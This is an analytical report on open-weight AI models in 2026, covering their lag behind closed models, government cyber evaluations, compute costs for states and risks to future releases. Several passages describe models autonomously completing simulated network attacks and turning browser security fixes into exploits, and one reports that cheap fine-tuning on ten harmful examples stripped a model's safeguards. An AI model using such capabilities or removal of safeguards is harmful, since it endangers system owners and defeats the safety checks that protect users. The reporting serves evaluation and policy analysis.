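The article puts GLM's share at zero in the first two weeks, but its daily figures imply a little under 2 percent. Anthropic lost about 3 percentage points after the week of Fable's release, while the four other Chinese developers together lost more than 8. Much of GLM's growth therefore probably came from people switching from other Chinese models, as they might have after any good release. The five Chinese developers' combined share did not rise during the ban.

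Open models were also gaining before June. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which tracks the ten largest developers on OpenRouter, found that open models' share grew from 40 percent in March to 60 percent by mid-June, while use of closed models also grew. Price is enough to explain much of this. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), compared with $50 for Fable.

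OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. Its figures exclude direct sales by Anthropic and OpenAI and models that people run on their own machines, so they would not include a ministry that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June because of the order.

Evidence of new national capacity is even weaker. The European Commission's plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years dates from 3 June, nine days before the order, and the Commission had not settled how to pay for the wider package. Macron did promise money after the order, but data centres take years to build, so even a government that decided in June to reduce its dependence would have little new capacity by December.

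## How close are open-weight models to the best closed ones?

The best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performs about as well overall as the best closed models did three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. On cybersecurity, the skill that governments have measured most carefully, recent estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models range from four to seven months.

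### Counting the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first scored as high. It uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, another open model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, had 368.

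The lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Even a state that downloads every new open model immediately will therefore usually be further behind than the release-day figures. It also has to wait for the weights. Moonshot was already selling online access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

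Epoch AI averaged over these ups and downs. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test favors open models, because Epoch recalculated its index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average would be six months.

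A lag in months also depends on how fast closed models are improving. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap widened as competitors released new models, though some of the difference may come from changes that Artificial Analysis makes to the index's tests from time to time.

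### Why the real gap may be larger

Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that closed developers may have better models they have not released. A dependent state could not have bought those models anyway, so the lag behind released models is the right measure of what it would lose if a supplier cut it off. But unreleased models matter a great deal in a comparison of the United States and China.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch thinks open developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks than closed developers do. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) saw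 "some brittleness" in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, though he works at Anthropic, a competitor.

K3.1 Pro's uneven results fit this suspicion. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well coding agents work at a computer's command line, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Opus 5.5. But it came only 13th on Agent Arena, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That ranking is based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave agents real tasks, and it uses signals such as whether users confirmed that a task was done, praised the agent or corrected it. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model there, and some of the twelve entries above it may be variants of the same few closed models.

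The lag also varies by skill. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*. A state choosing a model for one job should therefore test it on that job, since an overall index is a poor guide to, for example, how well a model translates into Khmer.

### The test of Kimi K3

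Kimi K3 shows how large these differences can be. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 along with results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published much weaker results for the model in cybersecurity.

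The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 tasks based on recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each. The other is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

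| | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The 76 percent figure comes from The Decoder's report on the assessment. GLM-5.2, the best open model for cybersecurity a month earlier, had scored 24 percent and reached step 11 on average. Open models were therefore improving quickly, though they were far behind.

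The institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability used only ExploitBench. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to above 40 percent. The simulated network was also built with a route through it, and had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network, which is much easier than breaking into a well-guarded ministry.

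The comparison also favoured the American models, because the institutes tested them with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work. For a foreign security team without special access, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than in the table. Hugging Face was in this position in July, when Claude blocked much of its investigation but GLM-5.2 did not.

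### Is the cyber gap closing?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, used such results to estimate how many months open models lag behind the best closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. This gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

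Later estimates are in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it to Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in presenting open competitors as dangerous, but the five-month gap is close to Epoch's estimate.

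In December AISI tested Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 came out in June and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is too small to mean much. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

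*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights, which makes this result more surprising. The model's lag on that skill may therefore be longer than five months.

### How followers manage with less compute

The overall lag has gone up and down for two years without a clear trend. Raschka gives these figures for the day each model's weights came out.

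| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI had released the first well-known one, o1-preview, 130 days before R1. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release, although by Raschka's measure Llama 3.1 had been closer. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and later estimated four months for early 2026.

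Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, called K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1. It said DeepSeek got close with R1 by adopting a new idea very quickly, while Moonshot did so with K3 by improving every known part of the process, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Epoch AI's data suggest that developers who follow the leaders need much less compute. The May 2025 version of R1 scored about the same on Epoch's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, but took about an eighth as much computation to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4, from July 2025, with about one-ninetieth of the computation. These ratios are rough. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and training totals leave out experiments done before the final run.

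General progress in algorithms explains only a small part of the saving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower three months behind needs about a quarter less computation, far short of the seven-eighths saving. Followers can also copy published methods and avoid repeating experiments that failed for others. Open developers publish methods too. Moonshot, for example, published a change to how a model's layers pass information to each other that gave the same performance with 20 percent less training computation.

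Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This can be much cheaper than reinforcement learning, where a model may need many failed attempts to find one good solution.

Closed developers object that distillation breaks their terms of use and lets competitors benefit from their spending. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek has said that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but that its training data included some web pages containing AI-written text.

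Outsiders cannot tell how much of the catching up comes from distillation. The Decoder suggested that it might explain K3's poor results on exploits. That is plausible, because closed models' filters block many answers about exploits, so a company can't train on them. But three months later K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, even though Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, so Moonshot could hardly have copied much from it. According to Maier, the main change from K3 was a lot of additional reinforcement learning. Distillation probably speeds followers up, but they could still make progress without it.

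### How much do people use open models?

Developers now use open models on a large scale. Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to an August 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis. That is about 5,000 tokens for every person on Earth. SemiAnalysis also found that R1 had seen little economic use despite its fame, unlike GLM-5.3 and K3.

Token counts exaggerate useful work, because an agent rereads the same files and instructions many times during a task. They also inflate the share of cheap models, because customers can afford to use them wastefully. K3.1 Pro's output costs $10 per million tokens, half as much as Opus 5.5's, according to Willison. Open models accounted for 60 percent of tokens among the largest developers on OpenRouter in June, but their share of spending was probably much smaller.

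Download counts from Hugging Face have different biases. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and hobbyists favour small models that fit on their own computers, but one download by a cloud company may serve millions of people. A ministry running its own copy is the use that matters most for a state's independence, and it is also the hardest to count.

### When a few months matter

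A lag matters most when a state competes directly with someone who has a better model, and cyber defence is the clearest case. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone can get similar abilities. A state without access to closed models gets no such time, because it receives each new open model on the same day as criminals do. Against a government with the latest closed models, it stays several months behind.

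Attackers can already do harm with open models. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that such advances make it impossible to keep these abilities from malicious users. Defenders can use the same models, though. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs when it announced GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

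Low prices make up for some of the open-weight models' lag. One run through AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A defender could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help with tasks it sometimes gets right but not with tasks it can't do.

The lag's effect on military use depends on how quickly the work changes. An intelligence agency that searches intercepted messages with an older model may miss things its opponent would find. But a drone that takes five years to develop and test will carry an old model in any case, and a few months make little difference to planning repairs or deliveries.

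Among research fields, the lag matters most in AI, because a better model helps its developers build the next one. A laboratory racing to make a discovery could also lose to a competitor with a better model. The losing laboratory's country would still benefit from the discovery once someone published it, unless the winner kept it secret or patented it.

For most office work, translation and public services, a better model adds little once the current one can reliably summarise a contract or answer a question about pensions. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June, Hua found that programmers got about as much done with the next best model. A ministry that approves a new model once a year will on average be using one chosen six months ago, so choosing open models would put it roughly nine to twelve months behind instead of six. Many of these tasks don't need the largest models either. In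 August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

Small differences in reliability could matter more as governments give agents longer tasks, because they compound over many steps. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 61 percent of tasks, while one that is right 97 percent of the time finishes only 22 percent. Checking the work at intermediate steps would reduce the difference, so a state that relies on older models for such tasks will need more human supervision.

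## What does it take for a state to run an open model itself?

A state that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it but must pay for inference as long as it uses the model. Eight of the newest chips can run Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, for a small team. By the estimates below, a ministry of 10,000 people would need about 64 chips for everyday questions, and a country of 50 million people who use AI agents heavily would need about 190,000. Renting 190,000 chips for a year would cost more than a frontier training run.

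### Fitting the model into memory

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. The chips read weights for every token they produce, so the whole model has to fit in their fast memory. Holding the weights alone takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, such as H100s, or eight with 192 gigabytes each.

Both numbers are slightly too low. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page published with the weights, gives the format as MXFP4, in which each small block of four-bit weights also has a shared scaling factor. Some parts of the model use more bits, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes. Holding it would take 20 H100s, and it is slightly too large for eight 192-gigabyte chips.

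The model also needs working memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 16 Nvidia B200s. Moonshot recommends linked groups of at least 64 chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

Working memory limits how many people can use the model at once. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of a rival program, puts the requirement at about 27 kilobytes per token of conversation. The median coding-agent request in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* contains 142,000 tokens of input, which would take nearly 4 gigabytes. In the simplest arrangement, every chip keeps its own copy of each conversation, so the roughly 740 gigabytes left on eight B300s would hold about two dozen conversations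 of that length. Dividing each conversation among the chips makes room for almost eight times as many.

### From tokens to chips

K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, because most of the model consists of 896 blocks called experts and it uses just 16 of them per token. Each active weight takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 208 billion operations. A chip of the B300's generation can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough in theory to process about 22,000 tokens a second.

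Real speeds are about a tenth of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. vLLM measured just over 2,000 tokens per second per chip under heavy load on GB300s, which are B300 processors in a larger linked rack. LMSYS reached 2,633.

Suppose each of a ministry's 10,000 employees asks a model 20 questions a day. Each question comes with an 8,000-token document (about 15 pages), and the model writes a 1,000-token reply. The ministry then uses 1.8 billion tokens a day, or 62,500 a second over eight working hours. If peak demand is twice the average and each chip handles 2,000 tokens a second, the ministry needs 63 chips, or eight servers with eight chips each. This estimate is cautious because it assumes a chip reads tokens no faster than it writes them. If each chip could write 2,000 tokens a second on top of reading the documents, the eight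 chips needed for memory would be enough.

Agents use far more tokens. 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) puts an everyday question at about 1,000 tokens and a day of continuous work by a coding agent at up to 7 million. Most of these are input the model has already processed, and the chips can store the results instead of recomputing them. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), which replayed recorded coding sessions, therefore measured a higher speed, 6,083 tokens per second per chip, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. At that speed, the ministry would need about 80 more chips if one employee in ten ran an agent all day, and about 800 if everyone did.

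Suppose one person in seven in a country of 50 million runs an agent all day. That averages a million tokens a day per person, or 50 trillion for the country. If peak demand is twice the daily average, the country needs about 190,000 B300s. This result depends most on how many tokens people use and how fast the chips are. The speeds for the other chips come from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026).

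| Tokens per person per day | GB300 (8,047 a second) | B300 (6,083) | MI355X (1,622) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 | 50,000 | 67,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 million | 140,000 | 190,000 | 710,000 |
| 7 million | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 5.0 million |

The top row is roughly China's average in June 2026, when the country used more than 500 trillion tokens a day, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). An official count with a narrower definition puts daily use at 175 trillion, or about 125,000 per person. Even the bottom row could be too low for heavy users. The 8,271 coding sessions that SemiAnalysis examined used an average of 74 million tokens each, although 99 percent of those tokens came from the cache.

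### Compared with training, and with the chips countries have

Renting a B300 costs $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. At those prices, the ministry's 64 chips would cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million a year, or up to $170 per employee. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. Open weights therefore remove more than 99 percent of the cost of having such a model for a single ministry.

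The country's 190,000 chips would cost $3.8 billion to $5 billion a year, more than either estimate for a training run. A government that could afford this could probably also afford to train a model, though it might lack the researchers to make a good one.

Power would be a problem too. Each rack of 72 chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, so 190,000 chips would need over 260 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts. Even without spare capacity for busy hours, the country would need 36 facilities the size of a new one in Beijing. That facility can process 1.4 trillion tokens a day, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026).

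There are few public counts of AI chips in individual middle-income countries, so only a rough comparison is possible. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allocated India about 50,000 H100s over three years, equivalent to some 22,000 B300s, for 1.4 billion people. The ageing chips in Córdoba and Qhala's need to rent compute abroad suggest that Argentina and Kenya have far less. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that data centres in most countries have no GPUs suitable for advanced inference, so these countries must either run small models on ordinary servers or send data abroad.

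A ministry's 64 chips are much easier to get. They are equivalent to about 150 H100s, less than a tenth of what a single buyer could have ordered each year under the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. Most states could therefore run a large open model for their most important offices, but few could offer one to everybody.

### Smaller models and older chips

The easiest way to need fewer chips is to use a smaller model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models ranging from 0.9 billion weights, for phones, to 375 billion, of which 23 billion are active for each token. At four bits per weight, the largest would fit on one B300 chip, and the 32-billion-weight model would fit on a good consumer graphics card.

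Developers already do most of their routine work this way. In the last week of November, the four most used models on OpenRouter were all "flash" versions, designed to be cheap and fast (宋, 2026, *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*). The second most used, Tencent's Hy4 flash, has 12 billion active weights, about a ninth as many as K3. If it were proportionally faster, a country that used it for nine-tenths of the work and K3 for the rest would need about 39,000 chips instead of 190,000.

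Lower precision has already saved most of the space it can. Storing K3 at 16 bits per weight would take 5.6 terabytes, four times as much as at four bits. Moonshot trained the model to work at four bits, which avoids the loss of quality that often comes from compressing a finished model. Going below four bits would probably make the answers worse.

Older chips may be easier to obtain, but a state needs more of them. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, one user reported running K3 on 16 H200s, which are one generation older than the B200. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, the GB300 processes up to 169 times as many tokens per second as the H200. That ratio is misleading, because the H200s were serving about one agent and the GB300s about 48. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) add in *AgentX* that the software's developers had not focused on tuning K3 for the older generation.

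On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a smaller model, they found the H200 competitive with the B200 for its price as long as few people used it at once. With many users, the H200 ran short of memory. Old chips also do less work with the same amount of electricity. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes a benchmark in which a megawatt supported 61,354 agents on GB300s and 2,594 on H200s. Old chips therefore suit a small government office better than a national service.

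K3 always reasons before it answers. If it wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the ministry's questions, total token use would roughly double. The number of chips needed might more than double, because writing a token takes more chip time than reading one.

### Do more chips get more out of the same weights?

Two states can download the same model and get different results from it, partly because one can run it faster. SemiAnalysis reports that a B300 chip running K3 processes 7,855 tokens per second in total when each user gets 30 tokens per second, but only 2,027 when each user gets 200. A state that wants its agents to work almost seven times as fast therefore needs nearly four times as many chips for the same amount of work. The speed might be worth the extra chips during a cyberattack.

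A state with few chips may also have to limit how long the model reasons. K3 has three settings for this, and Moonshot AI used the highest for all its published scores. The vLLM project warns that low scores on K3 more often come from answers being cut off than from wrong answers. A state that rations tokens should therefore expect worse results than the published scores.

Extra chips also let a state make more attempts at a task. K3 completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, a state that runs ten copies has a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and with 50 copies the chance is above 99 percent. Repeated attempts help here because a successful intrusion is easy to recognise. They help much less with drafting a pension reform, since somebody has to read every draft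 and decide which is best.

More attempts do little for tasks beyond the model's ability. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome on the 41 browser flaws in the institute's other test, and running more copies would help only if each attempt had a small chance of success rather than none. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a small model given enough computation can outperform a larger one on reasoning tasks, but does not measure how much computation that takes.

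A state with more chips can therefore get more from the same weights in hacking, software and research problems with answers that a computer can check. This is much less true of office work, where chips beyond those needed to meet demand would mostly sit idle. Open weights give a small state the same model as a large one, but in the areas where states compete most directly, the large state can run it faster and many more times.

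### Adapting a model to a national language

Fine-tuning is usually the cheapest way to adapt a model to a country's language, laws and institutions. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at less than $10 million per model. A team gathers good text and example questions with answers, then trains the downloaded model on them. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so training needs far less memory.

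Even K3 can be adapted quickly. LMSYS trained K3's released weights using LoRA with reinforcement learning, and in 12 hours the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. The starting score is surprisingly low for a model this strong, so K3 may partly have learned to finish its answers within a length limit. It is also easier to train a model this way on mathematics than on translation, because a program can mark the answers.

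Fine-tuning works best when the model has already been trained on some text in the language. If its training included little Khmer, the team needs a lot of new text, which may not exist in digital form. The model also has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments, called tokens, that it reads and writes. If few of these are Khmer, each word is split into many tokens, so the same answer takes longer and costs more than in English. Fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

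Fine-tuning can also damage a model's safeguards. Gomes describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples chosen to cause harm compromised them for less than 20 cents. A ministry would not choose such examples deliberately, but it should repeat its safety tests after every round of training. It also has to repeat much of the fine-tuning whenever it moves to a new base model. A government that wants to keep up with open releases should budget for this every year or so.

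### The people who run and test it

A state also needs engineers, because open models come with little support. When K3 came out, vLLM reported that the model sometimes wrote instructions to other programs in a format that its own software could not read. Quilici and colleagues reported that the standard software for AMD's chips was unusable for long agent sessions in the first week. A closed developer would fix such faults for its customers, but a ministry running its own copy has to find a workaround or wait for a fix.

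Good engineers can greatly reduce the amount of hardware needed. LMSYS raised K3's speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens a second by improving only the software. Ministries can use most of this work for free, but they need people who can install it, adjust it to their own chips and notice when an update makes answers worse.

A state also has to test whether a model is good enough, in the national language, using questions that officials ask and answers that experts have checked. Security specialists need to examine what an agent can reach on the government's network and what it does when it gets stuck. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate tens of millions of dollars a year for independent evaluation and for training people to operate and adapt the systems. That is many times the rental bill for the ministry's 64 chips, so small countries have good reason to share evaluators. They can share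 tests of coding or network security, but Cambodia would need its own tests of Khmer and Cambodian law.

### Owned chips or a foreign cloud

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting, and using an open one to owning. Its author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed an open letter in favour of open weights. The comparison holds for the weights but not for rented chips. Still, a ministry that runs K3 on a foreign cloud can move its model to another provider, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

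Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally, keeping enough domestic computing power to run them, and regularly testing the switch from foreign services. They estimate that the computing for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is much more than the estimate for one ministry, but it would cover many organisations.

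Buying chips can be cheaper than renting them if they are always in use. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at three to five billion dollars, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Renting a B300 around the clock costs $20,000 to $26,000 a year, so a purchased chip would pay for itself in roughly one to two and a half years, leaving aside electricity and staff. But a ministry that needs its chips for only 40 hours a week could rent them for about a quarter of that annual cost. Buying would then take five to ten years to pay off, by which time the chips would be far out of date.

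For ordinary office work, the extra cost of owning chips is therefore best seen as insurance against losing access. A government can limit this cost by buying enough chips for the work that must continue in a crisis and renting the rest. It can also share its own chips between ministries, using them to answer questions during the day and for fine-tuning or long agent tasks at night.

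## Could the supply of new open models be cut off?

A state keeps the open-weight models it has downloaded, but developers don't have to release new ones. If they all stopped publishing weights, a ministry running Kimi K3.1 Pro would notice no difference at first, but it would then fall further behind the users of closed models as those models improved.

Most of the risk concerns Chinese developers, because they publish the best open models. Some threats to their next releases are further along than others.

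| Threat | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American limits on the chips Chinese developers can use | In force, with a grace period until 17 February 2027 for existing data centres |
| Chinese export controls on AI technology | Registration in force since 16 October; licences and bans only in draft |
| An American ban on using or hosting Chinese models | Proposed |
| Developers deciding not to publish | Already true of some leading Chinese models; a general retreat is speculative |

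### A shortage of chips

Moonshot AI usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The American rule of 19 November threatens that access by requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

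If open models were released less often, their average lag behind closed models would grow. Suppose each new model is three months behind on release, as Kimi K3 was. If the next one comes six months later, the lag climbs from three months to nine and averages six. With a year between releases, it climbs to fifteen months and averages nine. Developers with fewer chips would probably also be further behind on release. If that initial lag rose to five months, the average with yearly releases would be eleven months.

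This calculation assumes a single developer. If two companies each released a model once a year, six months apart, the average would be back at six months. Smaller updates help too. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro only 100 days after those of K3. But the American rule affects all Chinese developers, so they may all slow down together.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but the release is already late. One of the newspaper's sources partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old when the article appeared, so it can hardly explain the delay up to then. The American companies use the safeguards to protect their own products, and those restrictions would continue even if Washington withdrew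 the rule.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, a developer without enough chips for a bigger model can still improve the one it has.

Other evidence supports the anonymous sources' account, though they work at companies that have missed deadlines and may be glad to blame American policy. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a simultaneous clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen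 by 7 percent since the end of October. One would expect prices to fall if large customers were leaving, though prices also move for many other reasons.

The final training run accounts for only a small part of a developer's need for chips. The 760 or so H100s that a data centre can supply without a licence are far too few to train a model like Grok 4. They could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in less than three months at full speed, or in about eight months at a more realistic third of full speed, but K3 is a much larger model. A developer also needs chips for failed experiments, for reinforcement learning and for the customers of its own online service.

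Publishing weights partly eases the chip shortage for Chinese developers, because other companies can then serve the models on their own chips. A developer that kept its model closed would have to find the chips to serve every customer itself. The shortage therefore delays new models, but it also gives developers a reason to publish the ones they finish.

### Can Huawei fill the gap?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) takes these remarks from a text posted on GitHub. Epoch AI's import data suggest a higher figure, about a seventh of the American total, but 5 percent is close to the ratio of computing power owned by Chinese companies to that owned by the five largest American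 ones.

Liang was more hopeful about software. He said Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the programming system that most AI developers use. Chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to a model once its weights are public, so each open release gives Huawei another model to tune for. But Liang said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production capacity was still limited.

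Four weaker chips aren't quite a substitute for one good one, because they use more electricity and lose more time waiting for each other. Even if Huawei solved these problems, it would still have far too few chips, since its output of AI compute is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. Chinese companies also have less to spend. Cheung and Wang cite a US congressional commission's estimate that the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion.

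If Chinese developers lose access to foreign data centres, they will have to work with less computing power for several years. They have become good at this, and their models have stayed within a few months of the frontier on a fraction of the computation. They will probably keep releasing new models, but more slowly and further behind the frontier.

### Beijing's draft controls

The Chinese government could stop publication more directly. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology and submit frontier technology to export controls and a security assessment. In principle, they would not publish the technology most important to national security.

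Officials were considering similar ideas. In July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* noted at the time that the ministry had published no rule and made no decision.

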